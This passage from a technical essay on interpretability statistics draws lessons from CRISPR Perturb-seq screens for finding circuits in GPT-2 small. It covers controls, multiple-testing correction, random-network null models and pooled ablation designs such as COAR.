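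The corrupted prompts should use the same template with three unrelated names. Changing only the second "John" to "Sally", as in the earlier patching example, would hide some of the circuit. Activations in GPT-2 small depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the two prompts produce identical activations before the changed word. Previous Token Heads act just after the first "John", so patching would replace their output with an exact copy and would not detect them.

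## Controls and false positives

An ablation score is hard to interpret without a harmless intervention's score for comparison. Geneticists devote a good part of a screen to measuring this baseline. In *Scalable in vivo cardiac functional genomics with compressed AAV-Perturb-seq*, Kuznetsov, Li and colleagues (2026) knocked out 585 genes in the hearts of living mice, using four guides per gene. They added 1,000 guides that should have no effect, which made up 30% of the library.

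### What each control rules out

Half of those 1,000 guides were non-targeting. A cell that receives one is infected and sequenced like any other, so comparing it with a perturbed cell cancels out the effects of handling, but not the toxic effect of cutting DNA. The other 500 guides therefore cut "safe harbour" sites, where a cut should do no further harm. Kuznetsov and colleagues estimated almost no effect for either kind of guide, but were surprised to recover non-targeting guides less well than safe-harbour ones.

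Using several guides per gene guards against off-target effects, and some libraries use many. *Region-Level Design and Analysis of CRISPR Perturbation Screens with FRACTEL* analyses a library with about ten guides for each control gene and about 20 for each stretch of regulatory DNA. Agreement between guides can also support a finding that the statistics would miss. In *Multiplex, single-cell CRISPRa screening for cell type specific regulatory elements*, two guides against the same stretch of DNA both raised the expression of the gene *ASIC1*, which the statistical software had excluded because so few cells showed any of its RNA.

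A positive control is a perturbation with a known effect. It is usually a guide aimed at the start of a gene, which should change that gene's expression. Without positive controls, researchers can't tell whether a screen that finds nothing has failed.

### Calibrating a test on guides that do nothing

Researchers can also use non-targeting guides to test statistical methods. In *Robust differential expression testing for single-cell CRISPR screens*, Barry, Mason and colleagues (2024) paired every non-targeting guide with every measured gene and ran six common methods on the pairs. Most of the methods compared cells carrying one non-targeting guide with cells carrying the others. None of these guides has an effect, so any significant difference between the groups is a false discovery. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect,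 so a sound method's p-values on these pairs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. On one dataset, a method based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test produced over 9,000 false discoveries even after a strict correction for multiple testing. On another, the method MAST produced nearly 2,000. None of the six methods was well calibrated on every dataset.

Confounding was one cause of false positives. In one experiment, a non-targeting guide happened to be most common in the first of three batches of cells, where expression of the gene *FTH1* was also low. Without accounting for batch, the guide would have appeared to lower *FTH1* expression.

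Barry and colleagues wrote a method called SCEPTRE to deal with this. For one perturbation and one gene, it works as follows:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the gene's RNA count in each cell from the cell's perturbation and from technical factors such as its batch. Express the perturbation's estimated effect as a z-score, its size relative to its uncertainty.
2. Shuffle the perturbation labels among the cells many times, leaving everything else in place, and recompute the z-score each time.
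3. Fit a smooth curve to the shuffled z-scores, which show what chance alone produces.
4. Take as the p-value the share of the curve at least as extreme as the original z-score.

SCEPTRE averaged 0.7 false discoveries per dataset, about a tenth as many as the next best methods, and detected at least as many positive controls. Users first run it on null pairs, which match the real pairs in number and pass the same quality filters. If the p-values on the null pairs are too small, users fix the analysis before looking at the real pairs. *Integration of cell-specific gene expression and chromatin accessibility*, a study of genetic risk for neurodegenerative disease, followed this order.

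Shuffling works when each cell has one guide. *SCEPTRE improves calibration and sensitivity in single-cell CRISPR screen analysis* (Barry, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version that handles cells with many guides. Sequencing such a cell more deeply detects more guides and more RNA, so guides and expression are correlated even when no guide has an effect. This version estimates each cell's probability of showing the guide from its technical factors, then redraws the labels with those probabilities instead of shuffling them.

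In a circuit screen, the code assigns the ablations and records them exactly, so if it assigns them at random, a plain shuffle of the ablation labels gives a valid test. SCEPTRE's calibration check is the part of the method most worth copying. It runs the whole analysis on interventions that should have no effect and counts the false positives.

### Controls for a circuit search

| Control in a screen | What it rules out | Counterpart in a network |
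|---|---|---|
| Non-targeting guide | Effects of infection and measurement | Patching a component with its own output, which should change nothing |
| Safe-harbour guide | Harm from cutting DNA anywhere | Patching from another prompt with the same answer, or ablating a random circuit of the same size |
| Several guides per gene | Off-target effects | Several corrupted prompts or replacement values per component |
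| Positive control | An experiment that could not have found anything | A component with a known effect, and a check that the ablation changed later activations |
| Permutation test | Patterns the analysis would find in any data | The same analysis on a randomly initialised model |

Patching a head with its own output only tests the code. A simple positive control, which also only tests the code, is to patch the whole residual stream at every position with its corrupted values. This must reproduce the corrupted output exactly.

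The same-answer patch is more informative, though it is a proposal here, not standard practice. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a suitable donor is "When Mary and John went to the school, John gave a ring to". The names and their roles are the same, so any change in the logit difference comes from mixing two sentences, not from losing information about the names. If patching a head from a prompt with new names lowered the logit difference by 0.12, and patching it from the same-answer prompt lowered it by 0.10 (both numbers are invented), only 0.02 of the head's apparent effect would be related to the names.

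For a fair comparison, the donor with new names should also have a new place and object. The two donors then differ only in the names, which makes a permutation test possible. The test randomly swaps the two scores within each prompt, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this many times to show what differences arise by chance. The control does not account for the false information about who is in the sentence that a patch with new names inserts and a same-answer patch doesn't. Using several sets of new names per prompt would at least show whether the effect depends on the particular names inserted.

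### A null hypothesis without noise

In a genetic screen, the null hypothesis is usually that a perturbation has no effect and that any difference between two groups of cells is due to chance. A network has no such noise, so if patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.0001 on some prompt, the head has an effect of 0.0001 on that prompt. Almost every component has some effect, since later layers take the whole residual stream as input, so rejecting the null hypothesis is uninformative.

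A useful null hypothesis needs two changes. The first is to treat the prompts as the random sample. Méloux and colleagues define the importance of a component e as its average score over all the clean and corrupted prompts that make up the task:

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)].

A researcher has only some of the prompts, so the average is uncertain. The second change is a minimum effect size δ, chosen in advance. The null hypothesis becomes |μₑ| ≤ δ, and for n independent prompts with mean score s̄ and standard deviation s, an approximate test statistic is

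z = (|s̄| − δ) / (s/√n).

Suppose a head has a mean score of −0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.15 over 1,000 prompts (again invented). A test against zero gives z = 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.01, so the head looks significant. With 100,000 prompts, z would be 25. But the effect is only a third of one percent of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A test for an effect larger than δ = 0.05 gives a negative z, however many prompts one adds. The scores from same-answer patches would be a sensible guide to choosing δ.

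A head that raises the logit difference on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half has a mean effect of zero, so the mean absolute effect is worth checking too. Also, 1,000 IOI sentences from 15 templates are not independent samples, and for a claim about new wordings, the effective sample size may be closer to 15.

### Thirty-two thousand tests

Searching edges rather than heads creates many more chances for error. Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, of which 28,512 run from one head to another. There are so many of these because an earlier head can feed a later one through three separate inputs. The query and key inputs determine where the later head attends, and the value input determines what it copies. Another 3,744 edges connect heads to the embedding or the MLP layers, 78 connect the embedding and MLP layers to each other, and 157 lead to the output.

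If none of the 32,491 edges mattered, testing each at a significance threshold of 0.05 would still give about 1,625 false positives. That is more than the 1,041 edges in the version of the IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues use. Even a screen of the 144 heads would give about seven false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.0000015. This limits the chance of even one false edge, at the cost of missing many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

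p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q,

where q is the false discovery rate one will accept. It then keeps every edge up to that rank. Here are the five smallest of ten invented p-values, with q = 0.05:

| Rank i | p-value | Threshold (i/10 × 0.05) | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |

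If the other five p-values are all above 0.05, the largest rank that passes is 4, so the procedure keeps the first four edges, including the third, whose p-value is above its own threshold. Without correction, the first five edges would all pass, and with Bonferroni only the first would.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applied false discovery rate control at 0.05 to the 28,512 edges between heads in GPT-2 and kept 1,051, with at most about 53 expected to be false. Although the map covers communication between heads in general rather than one behaviour, one cluster of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three IOI Name Movers.

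The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Tests of edges that share a head may not meet this assumption. The guarantee for the Benjamini–Yekutieli version holds under any dependence, but this version divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,491 edges. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses it on recordings from biological neurons.

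Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if the test uses the wrong null hypothesis. With enough prompts, nearly every edge will have an effect significantly different from zero, even after Bonferroni correction. The choice of δ, the minimum effect size that counts, probably matters more than the choice of correction.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Testing edges one by one does not show whether the resulting circuit is any good as a whole. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote tests for this and applied them to six known circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

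- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse, within a tolerance ε of 0.1. The IOI circuit did better on only 24% of prompts.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the model's remaining performance should be unrelated to its original performance. A permutation test checks this by shuffling the original scores among the prompts.
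- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To see what an unnecessary edge looks like, the test adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the new edges, thousands of times. An edge of the circuit fails if removing it matters no more than most of these removals, after a Bonferroni correction.

The IOI circuit and the circuit for completing years failed all three tests. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests, and a circuit for repeating earlier text in a two-layer model passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit that completes Python documentation is listed as minimal in the main table, but in an appendix fewer than half of its edges stand out from random ones.

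A circuit passes each of the three strict tests unless the data show a flaw, so a small or noisy experiment makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real flaws.

Their other two tests compare the circuit with circuits built from random paths between the model's input and output. In the sufficiency test, the IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size is still likely to lack an essential edge, though, and leaving out just one may be enough to ruin it. Random circuits of the same size as the IOI circuit are even easier to beat. A harder comparison would also match location, for example by drawing 26 random heads with the same number in each layer as the published circuit. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) made an early comparison with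 circuits of similar size and location. Those that shared no attention heads, or no MLP layers, with the original performed very poorly.

The last test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. The IOI circuit passed against random circuits of its own size. But when the removed components' activations were replaced with activations from corrupted prompts, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model, which did not happen with zero ablation. A large drop in performance after an ablation doesn't prove that a circuit is the right one. These tests also evaluate a circuit that has already been found, as Méloux and colleagues point out, so they don't show whether a search on new prompts would find it again.

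### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and looked for brain regions that responded. Standard analyses found some because they tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and others, 2025) reports similar false positives in a BERT language model with random weights. Some of the untrained model's activations correlated (p < 0.05) with whether a film review was positive.

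Correcting for multiple tests removes that example. It does not help when an analysis finds a strong signal that would also be there in an untrained network. For such cases the paper proposes running the same method on B networks that lack the mechanism in question. If T is the measure of how well an explanation fits, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null networks with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

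The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null networks are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper compares probes, simple classifiers that predict some property from a model's activations, on trained BERT and on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the encoding of the words and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore find it without the model having computed it.

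These experiments do not test circuits directly. GPT-2 small with random weights cannot do the IOI task, so a circuit has no behaviour to preserve. A search that always keeps the top 1,000 edges will still return 1,000 edges, which is a reason not to trust a circuit just because a search returned it. *The Dead Salmons* also cites earlier work that found seemingly meaningful sparse features in random transformers, and many incompatible circuits in toy networks, including random ones. For IOI, milder null models are likely to be more useful, such as the trained network with one block re-initialised, or a checkpoint from early in training. Several of the nulls in the paper need no more than a single forward pass.

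### Simple baselines and ablations that do nothing

An explanation may beat a random network and still add nothing to a much simpler explanation. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this on Geneformer, the model trained on gene expression. Biologists have hoped to infer gene regulation from its attention, since a gene A that attends strongly to a gene B might regulate it. Kendiukhov used these attention scores to predict which genes change in the Replogle screen when CRISPRi knocks down another gene. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed gets a higher score than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

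Attention scored 0.704, and a plain correlation between the expression of the two genes scored 0.703. But a measure of how much each gene's expression varies, with no information about which gene was knocked down, scored 0.881. Combining three such simple properties gave 0.895, and adding attention to them lowered the score by 0.0004. Some genes change more readily than others whatever is perturbed, and attention seems to have predicted little beyond that. The pattern was the same in a second cell type.

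Circuit searches could use a similar baseline. Some heads may matter for almost any task, for instance because their outputs are large. One could rank the 144 heads by output size, or by the average damage their ablation does on unrelated tasks, and check whether the IOI scores add information beyond that ranking. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own, which suggests that this baseline would often be hard to beat.

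Kendiukhov also ablated attention heads in Geneformer, after ranking all 324 by how well their attention matched a database of known gene regulation. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads caused no significant loss in AUROC, which was still 0.701 with 50 removed. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. Taken at face value, these results mean that the heads that best match known regulation are among the least necessary.

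A null result like this could also mean that the ablation had no effect on the model. Kendiukhov ruled this out by showing that removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. But some of the ablations may still have been unable to change the measured scores. The baseline AUROC of 0.704 is the same as the score from attention in layer 13 of 18. If the experiment read its scores from that layer, removing heads in later layers, where the heads that match known regulation tend to be, could not have changed them. Removing all 18 heads of layer 14 did leave the AUROC exactly at baseline, which is consistent with this explanation. Checking the logits would not reveal the problem, because the logits come after every layer. It is safer to confirm that an ablation can change the quantity the experiment measures.

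A positive control would help settle the matter, but Kendiukhov acknowledges that there is no decisive one showing that the procedure can recover known causal regulation in a realistic setting. Circuit researchers are better placed because they can compile or train a network around a known circuit. Before searching GPT-2 small, they can run the search on this network with the same number of prompts per test and the same thresholds and corrections, and count how many of the true edges it finds.

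## Perturbing many components at once and separating their effects

The screen by Replogle and colleagues mixed its guides in one dish but excluded cells with more than one perturbed gene. A pooled design instead perturbs several genes in each cell, or several components in each run of a network, and separates their effects statistically. If the effects are roughly additive, this can save a lot of work. The case for pooling is weaker in networks than in cells, because networks allow some easy measurements that cells don't.

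### Weighing several things together

Suppose an experimenter measures the effects of two attention heads, A and B, with four runs: one with both heads intact, one with only A ablated, one with only B ablated, and one with both ablated. If the effects are additive, the difference between the two runs with B intact estimates A's effect, and so does the difference between the two runs with B ablated. The same four runs also give two estimates of B's effect, so every run helps measure both heads.

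A factorial design tests every combination of components. For 144 attention heads this would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, but a random sample of the combinations is enough when the effects are additive. The same reasoning applies to weighing light objects on an inaccurate balance. Weighing them in varying combinations, which statisticians call a weighing design, gives more accurate results than weighing each one alone.

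To see how much this helps with 144 heads, write the output of run i as

yᵢ = b + Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ + εᵢ,

where b is the output of the intact model, xᵢⱼ is 1 if run i ablates head j and 0 if it doesn't, βⱼ is the effect of head j, and εᵢ is independent noise with variance s². The experimenter can afford M runs.

Testing one head at a time with equal effort means dividing the runs among 145 arms, one for each head and one for the intact model. Each arm gets M/145 runs, so its average has variance 145s²/M. An estimated effect is the difference between two such averages:

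variance = 145s²/M + 145s²/M = 290s²/M.

Now suppose that every run ablates a random half of the heads, balanced so that each head is ablated in M/2 runs and intact in the other M/2. The estimated effect is the difference between the averages of these two halves:

variance = 2s²/M + 2s²/M = 4s²/M.

The effects of the other 143 heads cancel out, because each head is ablated equally often in both halves. In a purely random design they cancel only approximately, but a regression on all the heads at once removes the remainder, with little loss of precision if M is much larger than 144.

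The pooled design is therefore about 72 times as efficient. The comparison is slightly unfair to the one-at-a-time design, which does better with more runs of the intact model because every estimate uses them. With 12 times as many runs for the intact model as for each head, its variance falls to 169s²/M, which is still 42 times that of the pooled design.

Ablating half a network may do too much damage, so it matters how much of the gain survives with a smaller fraction p. Each head is then ablated in Mp runs and intact in M(1 − p), which gives

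variance = s²/(Mp) + s²/(M(1 − p)) = s²/(Mp(1 − p)).

| Fraction of heads ablated | Average number of heads per run | Variance of an estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 4s²/M |
| 25% | 36 | 5.3s²/M |
| 10% | 14.4 | 11.1s²/M |
| 5% | 7.2 | 21.1s²/M |
| 2.5% | 3.6 | 41.0s²/M |
| One at a time, equal arms | 1 | 290s²/M |

Even with only seven heads per run, the design is eight times as efficient as the better version of one-at-a-time testing.

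### Fewer runs than components

Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are unknowns, here 145. According to compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, fewer runs are enough if most of the effects are zero.

If exactly one of the 144 heads has any effect and there is no noise, eight runs are enough to find it. Each head gets a number from 1 to 144, written as eight binary digits, and run i ablates every head whose i-th digit is 1. The output changes only in the runs that ablate the head with an effect, so the pattern of changes gives that head's number in binary. Ablating random combinations works similarly when several heads have effects. If k of n components have an effect, on the order of k log n runs are enough to find them and estimate their effects.

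The estimation needs a method that prefers solutions with few non-zero effects. The usual choice is LASSO, which picks the effects that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes small ones to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero effects.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring single cell expression profiles from overlapped pooling sequencing data*, randomly pooled cells instead of perturbations. They put genetic material from 54 cells into overlapping pools, and each cell had an even chance of going into each pool. From 28 pools they reconstructed the expression profiles of all 54 cells, which had an average correlation of 0.875 with profiles from sequencing the cells separately. Pooling roughly halved the cost of preparing the samples. They used the k log(n/k) version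 of the rule, which shows more clearly how the saving disappears as k approaches n.

For IOI, the saving in runs would be small. If the 26 published heads are the ones that matter, k log(n/k) is about 45, and the number of runs needed is this multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise and the design. If the constant is about three, one might as well use the 145 runs it takes to test the heads one at a time. The saving could be larger for edges. Conmy and colleagues' version of the circuit contains 1,041 of 32,491 edges, so k log(n/k) is about 3,600, before multiplying by the constant.

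All this assumes that the effects are sparse and additive. If many components have small effects, LASSO sets some of their estimates to zero and distorts others. If the effects aren't additive, the estimates include part of the interactions between components.

### Compressed Perturb-seq

Yao and colleagues tested these ideas on 598 genes with suspected roles in immunity. They turned a human leukaemia cell line into cells resembling macrophages, a type of immune cell, and exposed them to a bacterial molecule that triggers inflammation. The library had four guides per gene and 1,000 control guides.

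The team pooled perturbations in two ways. In cell-pooling, each cell has about one perturbed gene, but the team overloads the machine that isolates cells in droplets, so some droplets contain several cells. A droplet's RNA profile is then an average over its cells. In guide-pooling, each droplet holds one cell, but a high dose of virus gives many cells several guides. The team ran a large conventional screen alongside each.

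| | Cell-pooling | Guide-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Knockout with Cas9 | Knockdown with CRISPRi |
| Pooled data analysed | 32,700 droplets | 8,448 cells with at least three guides |
| Conventional screen | 86,954 droplets | 66,283 cells |
| Significant effects in the pooled data | 19,909 | 5,836 |
| Correlation of these with the conventional screen | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on the direction of the effect | 96% | 92% |

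Perturb-seq measures thousands of genes, and many of them rise and fall together. Yao and colleagues took advantage of this with an analysis called factorize-recover:

1. Make a table Y of each cell's expression, on a log scale and relative to control cells, and a table X that records which genes each cell had perturbed.
2. Factorize Y into Ũ × W. W describes ten groups of genes that change together, and Ũ gives the level of each group in each cell.
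3. Recover the effect of each perturbation on each group by using LASSO to find the table U for which X × U best matches Ũ.
4. Multiply U by W to get the effect of each perturbation on each gene.

They then shuffled the rows of X 500 times and repeated the last two steps to see what effects chance would produce. In theory the method needs on the order of (q + r) log n samples, where r is the number of groups and q is the largest number of perturbations that affect any one group. Both q and r should stay fairly small as a screen grows. The method works less well for a perturbation with an unusual effect that the ten groups don't capture.

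The correlations in the table cover only effects that were significant in the pooled data, so they don't show how many effects pooling missed. A better test is how well the pooled data predicted a held-out half of the conventional data, compared with the remaining conventional data. Data from one overloaded run of the droplet machine predicted the held-out half as well as data from four to six normal runs. With guide-pooling, each cell was about as useful for prediction as two conventional cells.

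Yao and colleagues estimate an overall saving of 4- to 20-fold for cell-pooling and about 10-fold for guide-pooling. The guide-pooling estimate comes from comparing about 3,200 guide-pooled cells, analysed with factorize-recover, with 36,000 conventional cells analysed with older methods. When both datasets are analysed with factorize-recover, pooling accounts for only a twofold saving, so most of the 10-fold saving came from the analysis, which also works on conventional screens.

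The screens also pointed to two genes with no previously known role in immunity, *XPR1* and *KIDINS220*. Their knockout profiles had a correlation of 0.97, the fourth highest among all 178,503 pairs of genes. In a follow-up experiment, knocking out either gene raised the secretion of an inflammatory protein about 2.6-fold.

Pooled cells contain combinations of perturbations, so they can also reveal interactions. But Yao and colleagues found no significant interaction between any two individual genes, even at a false discovery rate of 50%, because there were too few cells for each pair. They then grouped the genes by known function into 490 overlapping modules and tested whether two perturbations within a module had more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Three modules showed a significant interaction in the guide-pooled data, and none did in the much larger conventional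 screen. In one of the three, a module of genes for signalling by the inflammatory protein TNFα, a single perturbation lowered the inflammatory response, and a second lowered it by less than expected. They found no significant interactions between different modules.

In an earlier screen of mouse immune cells, a third of about 520,000 cells had more than one guide by chance. Yao and colleagues reanalysed the screen and found that cells with three guides gave the most accurate estimates. They recommend keeping cells with more than one guide, which Replogle and colleagues had removed.

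### Pooling in a living heart

Perturbing cells in a living organ can impair the organ as a whole. In a pilot for their mouse heart screen, Kuznetsov and colleagues gave mice a high dose of virus, about five copies per cell, carrying guides against five genes already linked to heart disease. All four chambers of the hearts became enlarged, so some of the changes in a cell might have come from the failing heart around it rather than from the cell's own guides.

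For the full screen they therefore used a much lower dose and selected the nuclei that glowed most brightly with a marker protein, which were likely to have picked up several viruses. This gave them 8,663 nuclei with an average of 4.63 perturbed genes. A few nuclei with 25 or more guides raised the average, and fewer than a third of the nuclei had three or more perturbed genes. Each gene was perturbed in about 70 nuclei. Knocking out any one of 65 genes changed the expression of at least 100 others, and the affected genes were often ones that cells need for their energy supply.

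The screen's results agreed only weakly with outside data. For two genes that other groups had knocked out in the heart, the results had correlations of 0.18 and 0.10 with the published effects on energy-related genes. Different experimental conditions may explain some of the disagreement, but the screen may also have been too small. Kuznetsov and colleagues planned its size by assuming that pooling makes each nucleus about 11 times as informative, based on the comparison of 3,200 with 36,000 cells.

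They too had to group genes to find interactions. Of 146 modules, 29 had a significant interaction among their own genes, and in 24 of the 28 pairs of larger groups, the two groups interacted. Nearly all of these interactions were sub-additive, meaning that two perturbations together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and only two were synergistic.

Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that pooled analysis may therefore overestimate the effects of single perturbations. But it seems more likely to underestimate a perturbation's effect in an otherwise intact cell. In an invented example, knocking out gene A or gene B alone lowers some measure by 1, and knocking out both lowers it by 1.2. With equal numbers of all four kinds of cell, the average change is −1.1 in cells without A and −0.5 in cells with A. The estimated effect of A is then −0.6, but its true effect in an intact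 cell is −1.

Neither screen provides much evidence about heavy pooling, because only a small share of the genes was perturbed in each cell and most perturbations had little effect. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, a guide-pooled cell had 2.5 guides on average, so at most about 0.4% of the genes under study were perturbed in it. The figure was about 0.8% in the heart screen. In the screens by Yao and colleagues, about 5% of the perturbed genes accounted for most of the significant effects, so a cell rarely had two important perturbations at once. By contrast, 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small belong to the published circuit, so ablating seven random heads will usually remove at least one of them and often two.

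### The same design in neural networks

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applied the pooled design to networks with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For one input at a time, COAR ablates a random fraction of the components, records the output, and repeats this many times. A linear regression then assigns each component a score. To check the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random subsets and compared the actual outputs with the sums of the scores.

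The experiments mainly used image classifiers, and the output measured was the score of the correct class minus that of the highest-scoring wrong class. In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 components, each run ablated 5% of them. Predictions for new subsets of ablated components had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating each component separately.

COAR also worked on language models. In GPT-2, the components were 64,512 weight vectors, each much smaller than a head, and the inputs were short children's stories. Shah and colleagues ablated 2.5% of the vectors in each of 200,000 runs. The average correlation was 0.85 for new subsets of the same size, 0.89 for subsets of 1% and 0.83 for subsets of 5%. In Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58.

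These results are good evidence that additive scores can predict a lot about joint ablations. A network's output on a given input has no noise, so the gap between 0.85 and a perfect correlation must come from interactions and from errors in the estimated scores. The results are weaker evidence that pooling saves work. Testing 64,512 components separately takes 64,513 runs per input, and COAR used three times as many. But on ResNet-50, with 22,720 components, COAR still predicted better than separate ablation when it used about 20,000 runs, a fifth of its original number.

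The test also favours COAR because COAR was fitted to random subsets similar to those in the test. A COAR score is a component's average effect in a network already missing 5% of its components, whereas ablating the component alone measures its effect in the intact network. The two numbers can both be correct and still differ widely if a backup head takes over when another head is ablated.

The scores were useful for changing a network's behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures in which a small blue square often marked aeroplanes, so it mistook many other objects for aeroplanes when the square was present. They scored the components on ten pairs of images with and without the square, then ablated 25 components chosen by their scores. Accuracy on images with the square rose from 37% to 84%, and accuracy on other images changed by at most one percentage point.

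Later methods apply similar regressions to a model's text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes one that ablates random parts of the input and uses LASSO to estimate how much each part contributed to the response. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a regression to the effects of removing steps from a model's written reasoning, but by default it removes one step at a time, so it gains nothing from pooling.

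### Why the gain is smaller in a network

The 72-fold gain from the weighing design depends on where the noise comes from. In IOI, the logit difference varies between prompts, but researchers can cancel much of this variation by running the same prompt with and without an ablation. Ablating a head also changes the logit difference more on some prompts than on others, and this variation remains.

Suppose this variation has variance τ² for each head that matters. Testing every head on each prompt takes 145 runs, so M runs cover M/145 prompts, and the variance of a head's average effect is 145τ²/M. In a pooled run, the other ablated heads add their own variation. If 26 heads matter, their effects vary independently, and each run ablates half of all heads on a new prompt, the variance is about 52τ²/M. Each new prompt also needs an intact run, and counting these runs doubles the variance to 104τ²/M.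 Pooling is then only 1.4 to 2.8 times as efficient as separate testing, although ablating a smaller fraction of heads would do somewhat better. If all 144 heads mattered equally, pooling half of them would be worse than testing them separately. These estimates also assume that effects add up.

Gradient methods further weaken the case for pooled designs. Attribution patching, the gradient estimate behind EAP, scores every component at once, and a pooled design could hardly need as little compute. For this reason, Li and Subramani chose gradient methods for their comparison of circuits.

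In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One of their tests used a small version of IOI with six names and 120 prompt pairs. The components were the query, key, value and output of every head at every token position. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by real patching. Patching random subsets needed fewer passes than patching every component in turn, and attribution patching needed fewer still. But attribution patching missed some important queries and keys, because attention weights respond to them very nonlinearly. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, corrected many of these errors.

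This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a pooled screen of the IOI task. It shows which method finds large patching effects with the least compute, but Kramár and colleagues did not check whether the components they found match the published circuit.

### How much of the network to ablate

A more basic problem is that heavy ablation destroys the behaviour being studied. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that a circuit made of a random half of a model's components typically has a faithfulness of about zero. Once the model can no longer tell the two names apart, ablating one more head changes little, so a design that ablates half the heads in every run would mostly measure differences between models that already fail at the task.

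The fraction of components that can safely be perturbed at once depends on the network. Shah and colleagues found that ablating 15% of the components greatly reduced the accuracy of their ResNet image classifiers but not that of a vision transformer. They chose fractions small enough to keep the network reasonably accurate and its outputs correlated with those of the intact network. The safe fraction can also be larger when the perturbation is weaker. When Shah and colleagues halved the output of the chosen components instead of setting it to zero, a small ResNet tolerated changes to 30% of its components at once, and the resulting scores also predicted the effects of setting components to zero. Halving the output is like a genetic knockdown, which Yao and colleagues used instead of a knockout in their guide-pooled screen to avoid the toxicity of many DNA cuts.

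There is also a statistical reason to keep the fraction small. Kramár and colleagues calculate the error in a pooled estimate when components interact in pairs. If βₙ is the effect of component n alone and σₙₘ is its interaction with component m, the expected estimate is

βₙ + p Σₘ σₙₘ.

The error grows in proportion to p. Reducing the ablated fraction from 50% to 5% cuts the error to a tenth but makes the variance s²/(Mp(1 − p)) about five times as large. More runs reduce the variance but not the error, so the smaller fraction is better when there are plenty of runs. Positive and negative interactions may cancel out, which would make the error small at any fraction.

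Arora and colleagues combine pooling with gradients, without fixing a fraction in advance. At each training step, their method draws a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components. It mixes activations from a corrupted prompt into the rest, then uses the gradient to adjust all the scores so that the model becomes more likely to give the right answer. Over many steps, this produces a ranking of the components that should work for circuits of any size.

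The method ranked first on the public leaderboard of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next method. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a circuit that matched the full model at every size would get about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits typically favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. The method is good at finding components that promote the right answer, which is different from finding how the model normally reaches it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the score and add another measure based on how often the circuit favours the right answer.

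### When pooling still pays

Pooling is most useful in a network when gradients are unavailable or unreliable. For example, a researcher may want to know which heads a model needs to solve mathematics problems, when each run generates a long solution and the output is whether the final answer is right. Bair and colleagues' pooled search over heads, described earlier, was for tasks of this kind. Kramár and colleagues also suggest pooling for large components such as whole layers, for which a linear estimate is less reliable, if there are too many combinations of layer and token position to patch each one.

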